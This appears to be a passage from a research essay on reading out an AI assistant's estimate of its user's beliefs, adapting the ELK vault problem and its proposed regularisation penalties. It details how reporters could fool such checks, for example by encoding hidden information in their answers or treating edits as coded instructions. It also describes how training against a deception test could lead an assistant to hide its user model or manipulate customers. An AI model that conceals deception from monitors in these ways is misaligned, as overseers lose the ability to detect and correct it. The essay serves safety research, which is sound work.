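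An own-view error would make this correction fail. Suppose the prompt fails, and the activations for the first block represent the vulnerability that the evaluator missed. The two blocks then have the same features, $(1,0,0,1)$, but scores of 5 and −3. The least-squares fit gives both blocks a score of 1, so code that deserves −3 counts as slightly good.

The correction also depends on what the evaluator believed. If the system misjudges what she noticed, even an accurate reading of its estimate will give the wrong correction. Asking her would give better labels for this purpose, though her answer may be a poor guide to the system's intent.

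### Describing the evaluator to the model

Evaluation-conditioned training, used in the addition experiment described earlier, involves naming the evaluator's flaws during training and describing a better evaluator afterwards. Harris and colleagues also tried it on political writing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses written from four political positions, two progressive and two conservative, with the position named in each prompt. They then asked for "unbiased" responses to 1,350 new pairs of prompts, each pair approaching a topic from opposite sides.

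The trained model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without the descriptions and 49.4% with randomly shuffled ones. The original model, which had seen none of the biased training data, scored 82.0%, so the method avoided just under half of the drop caused by ordinary training on that data. The grader was an AI model closely related to the one that wrote the training responses, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

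The addition experiment required less generalization from training to test. Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point, and accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. If the training examples covered that range evenly, both answers earned the same on average, and about half the examples already favoured the honest one. A model that could read the description of the evaluator could learn when honesty earned more. The test then described an evaluator who gave no points for accepting a wrong sum, which extended a pattern already present in training.

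For questions about users, the training prompts could state whether the labeller had seen one message, read the whole transcript or interviewed the user. After training, the prompt would describe a labeller who knows exactly what the user believes. This transfers well if the system itself answers, because its best prediction of that labeller's answer is its own estimate of the user's belief. A separate decoder given the same description might make its own guess about the user instead of reporting the system's estimate. If the prompt described a labeller who "knows everything", a model could answer with the facts and so make an own-view error.

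Researchers would also need to know how good each kind of label was, which they could estimate by interviewing some of the users. Harris and colleagues could tell which training runs had failed because they set the evaluator's suggestibility themselves and could check every sum. With interviews, researchers can check whether a read-out is right about the user, but not whether it reports the system's estimate.

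## Remedies that penalise the shortcut or test the read-out by intervention

When two read-outs give the same answers on all the training data, researchers can still choose between them by how they arrive at those answers. Christiano and colleagues try this with regularisation, which adds a penalty on some feature of the read-out, such as its size, to its loss on the questions. If the labels are correct, training favours the read-out with the smaller penalty. They consider five penalties and describe how a bad read-out could get around each. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas and received 197 proposals.

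This work was about diamonds and cameras, so how well its ideas work for a user's beliefs has to be inferred. In that setting, some of them would penalise the read-out that researchers want.

### Simple read-outs and stored user models

A penalty on complexity might favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the translator needs only a dictionary linking parts of the predictor to human concepts, while the simulator has to contain a description of how a person thinks. Christiano and colleagues object that the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on how people think. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the rule for counting the people in a room could be longer than a description of a human observer.

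The comparison changes if the system already has a user model. Let $p_u$ be the length of the instructions for finding the system's estimate of the user's belief in its activations. Let $h$ be the length of a description of a labeller that is good enough to reproduce the labeller's conclusions from the transcript. A complexity penalty favours the faithful user read-out over a labeller simulator built from scratch if

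$$p_u < h.$$

This seems likely for an assistant that adapts its replies to what users know, because the rest of the network must also be able to access the estimate.

But the same stored model gives a reporter about the world a cheap human simulator. Let $p_w$ be the length of the instructions for translating the system's own view. Without a user model, the faithful world read-out has to be simpler than a description of a person. With one, it has to satisfy

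$$p_w < \min(h, p_u).$$

Suppose, with invented lengths, that $h$ is 5,000, $p_u$ is 300 and $p_w$ is 400. The penalty favours the shorter length, so for questions about the user it favours the faithful read-out (300 against 5,000). For questions about the world, it would have favoured the faithful read-out (400 against 5,000), but it now favours the user's opinion (300 against 400). Labels from someone who knows more than the user would still count against that opinion.

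Both asymmetries are inferences, but the second has some published support. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained jointly with a predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's knowledge of people. They also warn that sharing weights to speed up the reporter's training could favour imitating people. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* argues that predicting human answers is a natural thing for an AI to learn, especially if its task already requires predicting humans. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless concentrate on simulators built from scratch, because preventing reuse would not eliminate them.

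The asymmetry that favours the user read-out has limits. A short set of instructions is also enough to read out the system's own view, so a complexity penalty does not protect against own-view errors. A system trained on people's ratings may also have a compact representation of how an outside reader would judge the conversation, and a labeller simulator that used it could be just as simple as the faithful read-out.

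### Speed and position in the computation

Penalising computation time has a similar rationale. The human simulator has to do its own inference, while the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues find this more promising than penalising complexity, because the amount of reusable work may grow with the predictor. But the translator also needs time to search a network with ten trillion nodes, and the human's simpler picture may be quick to work through. The training questions would have to slow down the simulator without defeating the translator, and some questions, such as those about an encrypted message, could defeat both.

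Long conversations might provide suitable questions about users. Suppose a customer's belief becomes clear only from remarks in messages 3, 40 and 112. If the assistant has kept track of her belief, a small decoder can read it directly, but would struggle to piece it together from traces of the three messages. This works only if the assistant has worked out the belief by the token that the decoder reads. If it looks the belief up only when a question requires it, as the models in the experiments by Prakash and colleagues did, the penalty counts against a faithful read-out applied before the lookup. The penalty also doesn't prevent own-view errors, since looking up the system's own view is just as fast.

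Another proposal penalises a reporter for relying on things the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief puts up a fake picture of the room, and the picture later tears. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it, but the simulator also needs the predictor's later computation of whether the tear will show on camera. In the counterexample, a thief disables the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. Before the predictor has computed whether the thief will take the diamond, a reporter can already determine that the owner will suspect nothing.

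The order in which a chat model computes its own view and the user's depends on the conversation. If a customer has just read the sign on the shop door, the assistant may need its own view of the date to estimate hers, and a penalty on late computation would favour an own-view error. If she states an opinion, her view may come first. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that early attention heads in Llama carried the user's answer and late ones carried the correct answer, so penalising late computation would push a truth probe towards a user-view error. Yet in the experiments with Alice and Bob, probes on middle layers tracked the truth better than probes on later layers, so no single rule about depth would suit all these cases.

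Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator needs only the video, so it would work equally well with another predictor, whereas a translator would produce gibberish if its predictor were swapped. A simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising a few details of its own predictor and answering badly when the predictor it is given doesn't match them.

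This idea also applies to users, and may be more useful as a test than as a penalty. Researchers could replace the shop's assistant with one that reads the same messages but treats every customer alike, like the earlier system that pasted one notice into every reply. A decoder that still gives perceptive answers about individual customers has probably failed the test. If researchers never use the test in training, the decoder won't have been rewarded for learning to pass it. The test requires the two assistants' activations to be similar enough for the decoder to read both.

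### Checks that beliefs fit together

Researchers could also look for patterns across many answers. In an example by Christiano and colleagues, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief from taking the diamond. Some plans have an innocent-looking feature with a 49% chance of corrupting the camera. The predictor understands this, but people think the chance is only 1%. With these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time, and a person who sees it looking safe considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely.

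| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% |

For the translator, the two events are independent, since their joint probability is about 0.5%, or roughly 49% of 1%. For the simulator, independence would give about 6%, but the joint probability is much lower because a person needs only one explanation for why the diamond looks safe. Researchers could therefore penalise this negative correlation. A bad reporter might learn to hide it, but would have to work out where people's expectations are wrong, which could take longer than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way to cheat always exists, though they don't consider the argument conclusive.

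The same negative correlation would not expose a labeller simulator, because a faithful read-out would show it too. A customer who writes "no rush" may believe that the sale runs until Sunday, or may not care about the sale. The assistant cannot see her mind any more than the labeller can, so both treat these as competing explanations.

Requiring a user's reported beliefs to be consistent could make the read-out less accurate. A customer might believe that the sale runs until Sunday and that the shop closes for repairs on Saturday, without noticing the conflict. If the assistant represents both beliefs, a read-out that reports them correctly is penalised. The assistant's own view is probably more coherent than its picture of a confused customer, so the penalty would encourage the read-out to report the assistant's view instead of the customer's. It would be safer to check only whether differently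 worded questions about the same belief get the same answer.

A prize-winning entry proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. For example, a thief might put a screen in front of the camera faster and faster, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The translator treats the ninth and tenth attempts almost identically, while the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The Alignment Research Center replied that the predictor might store facts as sentences, in which case inserting "not" would change its state only slightly, even though the new state describes a very different world.

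A faithful read-out of the owner's beliefs has to change suddenly at the tenth theft, because she sees the first nine and misses that one. The penalty would discourage this change just where the deception begins to succeed.

### Rewards for answers that vary

A human simulator gives the same answer whenever two situations look identical on camera, so some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center responded with a simulator that uses this state as a random seed. The simulator works out which possibilities a person would consider after watching the video, then uses unrelated details of the predictor's activations to pick one.

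A labeller simulator can do the same. If the transcript leaves it equally likely that a customer expects Saturday or Sunday, the simulator can answer "Saturday" whenever some unrelated neuron is above its usual value. Its answers then vary with the assistant's state but reveal nothing about the assistant's estimate of what the customer believes. An own-view read-out's answers vary even without this trick, because they change whenever new instructions change the assistant's view of the date.

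The most common attempt to repair this idea is to reward the reporter for answers that help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers are of little use to that AI, but the reporter can hide information in its choice of words. Restricting the reporter to short answers and checking that they are consistent makes this harder. The Alignment Research Center points out that the reporter could still encode information in its answers about facts that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

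A user's mind contains many such facts, since a customer asking about a sale doesn't mention most of her opinions. Researchers could limit the problem by letting the reporter answer only yes or no about one belief, and asking the second AI to predict from that answer how the assistant will treat the customer. This would reward answers that matter to the assistant's behaviour. But the reporter might still earn the reward by predicting the assistant's next reply and encoding that prediction in its yes or no.

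A related proposal compresses the predictor's state so that a reporter can answer questions from it but cannot reconstruct the video. In the case of an assistant's model of its user, the compression would remove the transcript and keep the assistant's estimate of the user, so a reporter that simulates the labeller would lack the evidence it needs. However, the compressor could simulate the labeller itself and pass on the conclusion. The Alignment Research Center raises the same objection in its vault example, though it is unsure whether a compressor could do this with a realistic amount of computation.

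### Why the read-out cannot be blind to minds

Some entrants proposed a training penalty, sometimes called mind-blindness, for the warning sign described earlier: a reporter whose activations help to predict people's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center objects that training could scramble the simulator's workings so thoroughly that another model could not adapt them to predict people. The scrambled simulator might still be simpler than the direct translator.

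For a read-out of the user's beliefs, the goal itself is wrong. Let $R$ be the read-out's activations, $\hat{u}$ its answer and $A$ what the user does next. The read-out computes its answer from its activations, so they contain at least as much information about the user's behaviour as the answer does:

$$I(R; A) \geq I(\hat{u}; A).$$

Here $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A faithful estimate of a customer's belief should help to predict when she will come to the shop. If training removed all information about her behaviour from the activations, the answers could no longer do this.

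A narrower version would stop the read-out from using information about the labeller while still letting it use information about the user. Researchers could penalise activations that predict how confident the labeller is, or how long the labeller takes to decide, beyond what the answer reveals. Scrambling could defeat this too. The original proposal still makes some sense for a world read-out, where a model of the user could cause user-view errors.

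| Remedy | Way around it in the vault | For a read-out of the user's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complexity | A large predictor makes translation complex | May favour the faithful read-out over a fresh simulation, but not over an own-view error |
| Penalise computation time | Simulating a person may be quick | Carries over if the system has already formed its estimate |
| Penalise late computation | What people will believe may be settled first | Fails, because the order varies |
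| Penalise working with many predictors | Memorise the right predictor | Carries over, best as a test |
| Penalise suspicious correlations | Learn to look consistent | Fails, because the system is also guessing |
| Require beliefs to fit together | Learn to look consistent | Reverses when the user is confused |
| Penalise sudden changes | The predictor's state may not change smoothly | Reverses when the user stops noticing |
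| Reward varying answers | Use the state as a random seed | Fails for the same reason, and an own-view read-out also varies |
| Reward usefulness to another AI | Hide a code in the answers | Carries over in part |
| Remove the observations | The compressor simulates a person | Carries over in part |
| Remove any model of a mind | Scramble the simulator | Reverses |

### Editing one belief at a time

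Christiano and colleagues note that someone looking for a neuron that represents the diamond might instead find one that represents a person's belief that the diamond is there. They suggest telling the two apart by how they relate to other neurons. Researchers studying user models want to find both kinds of representation, and can try to distinguish them by editing one at a time.

In the earlier example, the assistant thinks the sale ends on Friday and that the customer expects it to end on Sunday. Researchers could change only the assistant's representation of the customer's belief to Thursday, then undo that edit and change only its own view to Wednesday. After each edit, they would apply both read-outs and ask the assistant to write a notice for the shop window, which should depend on its own view, and to predict when this customer will come, which should depend on what it thinks she believes.

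| What researchers check | No edit | User's belief changed to Thursday | Own view changed to Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful user read-out | Sunday | Thursday | Sunday |
| User read-out with own-view error | Friday | Friday | Wednesday |
| Labeller simulator | No view | No view | No view |
| Faithful world read-out | Friday | Friday | Wednesday |
| World read-out with user-view error | Sunday | Thursday | Sunday |
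| Last day on the window notice | Friday | Friday | Wednesday |
| Expected visit | Saturday | By Thursday | Saturday |

Repeating this across many conversations would also reveal partial errors. Kamdar's accuracy figures allowed for his user probe returning the system's own view in up to 27% of conversations. A probe that did so in 27% of them would follow about 73% of edits to the user's belief and 27% of edits to the system's view. A faithful probe would follow every edit to the user's belief and none to the system's view.

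Changing the assistant's view can properly change its estimate of the user's belief, as with the customer who has just read the sign on the door. Researchers can control for this by using conversations where the user's belief has another source, such as her sister, or by restoring the original estimate after editing the assistant's view. When the assistant treats the user as an authority, editing its estimate of her belief can also change its own view, so researchers need to keep that view from changing.

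Finding the edits is harder. One prize-winning proposal uses the reporter to find them. Researchers choose a different answer, find the smallest change to the predictor that makes the reporter give it, rerun the later computation and judge whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that defeats this test by monitoring one small part of the predictor for tampering. When it detects a change there, it treats the change as a coded instruction and simulates a person answering as if the new fact were true. Its answers are then perfectly consistent, although the edit did not change the predictor's representation of the diamond.

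Transluce's gradient edits changed one decoder's answers much more than they changed Llama's behaviour, so the edits used to test a read-out should not come from that read-out, and the test has to include the assistant's behaviour. Researchers could instead derive the edits by comparing activations between conversations in which the customer has heard different dates, and averaging the differences over many sources of the date, such as her sister, an old leaflet and another shopper. Averaging should remove most traces of the particular words. For the assistant's own view of the date, they could vary its instructions in the same way.

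Some traces of the words might remain, and a labeller simulator could follow them. As a control, researchers could make an edit that replaces the sister with the leaflet but keeps the date. Neither read-out should change its answer about the date.

Passing would be good evidence that the read-out follows a representation of the user's belief and that the assistant uses the same representation, at least for edits and conversations like those in the test. It would not prove that the estimate matches what the customer believes, or that the assistant intends to mislead her. A read-out might follow edits correctly but simulate the labeller in unedited conversations, so researchers would still need to test it on ordinary conversations in which the labeller and the assistant disagree.

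Failure would be harder to interpret. If neither the read-outs nor the behaviour change, the edit may have missed the representation, which is one possible explanation for Kamdar's failed attempts at steering. If the behaviour changes as expected but the user read-out doesn't, the read-out is more likely to be at fault. But a network can store the same estimate in several places, and an edit may change the copy that guides behaviour without changing the copy that the read-out uses.

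### Training that makes self and other look alike

Carauleanu and co-authors proposed self-other overlap training, which is meant to reduce deception by making a model's activations more similar when it processes matching inputs about itself and about others. This could affect a deception test that looks for a difference between the system's own view and the belief it attributes to the user, although that effect is an inference rather than a measured result.

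In simplified form, let $a_{\text{self}}$ be the model's activations for a prompt about itself and $a_{\text{other}}$ its activations for the matching prompt about someone else. The training reduces a distance such as

$$\|a_{\text{self}} - a_{\text{other}}\|^2.$$

If this makes the assistant stop distinguishing the customer's view of the sale from its own, it can no longer plan to exploit her mistake. The deception test would correctly find no difference. But the assistant would also be worse at noticing that she needs correcting. The distance between the two representations is symmetrical, so training could also reduce it by moving the assistant's view towards the user's, which would look like sycophancy.

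The difference might instead disappear only in the layer or the kinds of prompt used for training. The assistant could still represent the customer's mistake elsewhere and act on it, while the test again showed no difference. Questions about false beliefs could help tell these outcomes apart. If the model still answers correctly that Noor expects oat milk when the pitcher contains almond milk, it still has some way of representing a mistaken person. That would be a reason to doubt a test that never finds a difference between the user's beliefs and the model's own.

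Overlap training could still reduce deception without removing this ability, because it might weaken the tendency to treat other people's interests differently but leave the representation of their beliefs intact. A deception test would then remain usable, but researchers would have to validate its read-outs again, because the training may have moved the representations being read.

### When the read-out becomes a training target

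A developer with a working deception test may be tempted to train the system to avoid setting it off. Suppose training subtracts $\lambda$ points from every reply that the test flags, and the test flags a fraction $f$ of replies. The system could avoid the penalty by becoming honest. It could also represent the users it deceives as well informed, so that the user read-out no longer finds a false belief. If this less accurate picture of users costs the system an average of $c$ points per reply on its other tasks, the distortion pays whenever

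$$\lambda f > c.$$

An accurate user model is useful, so $c$ may be large at first. But a system can avoid most of $c$ by keeping an accurate estimate where the read-out doesn't measure it. Even a small penalty could then favour concealment over honesty. This can happen even if the system has no information about the test, because gradient descent can favour any change in the activations that lowers the penalty.

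Rewarding an AI system when the read-out shows something good about the user has a similar effect. Suppose a shop rewards its AI assistant whenever the read-out indicates that a customer understands the returns policy. The assistant can earn the reward by explaining the policy better, by making customers confident in a mistaken understanding that the read-out accepts, or by representing them as understanding it when they don't. The shop can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

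Christiano and colleagues discuss a related danger: if plans are judged by how satisfied people will be afterwards, an AI might find it easier to manipulate those people than to achieve something useful. They suggest having someone outside the predicted future judge it, so that the AI gains nothing by making the people in it easier to please. Similarly, a shop could have an independent interviewer ask a sample of customers what the returns policy allows, and base the assistant's reward on their answers. The read-out would not be used in training, so it could still provide evidence about the assistant's user model.

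Developers could also keep several kinds of read-out in reserve. For the vault, Christiano and colleagues would train a varied set of reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. They warn that this works only if nobody has trained the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of variety. If five deception tests each wrongly flag 2% of honest conversations, then treating a conversation as suspect when any test flags it would wrongly flag at most 10% of honest conversations. The reserve tests should use different layers and tokens from any read-out used in training, because a system that has learned to hide its estimate from one read-out may also have hidden it from others that use the same ones.
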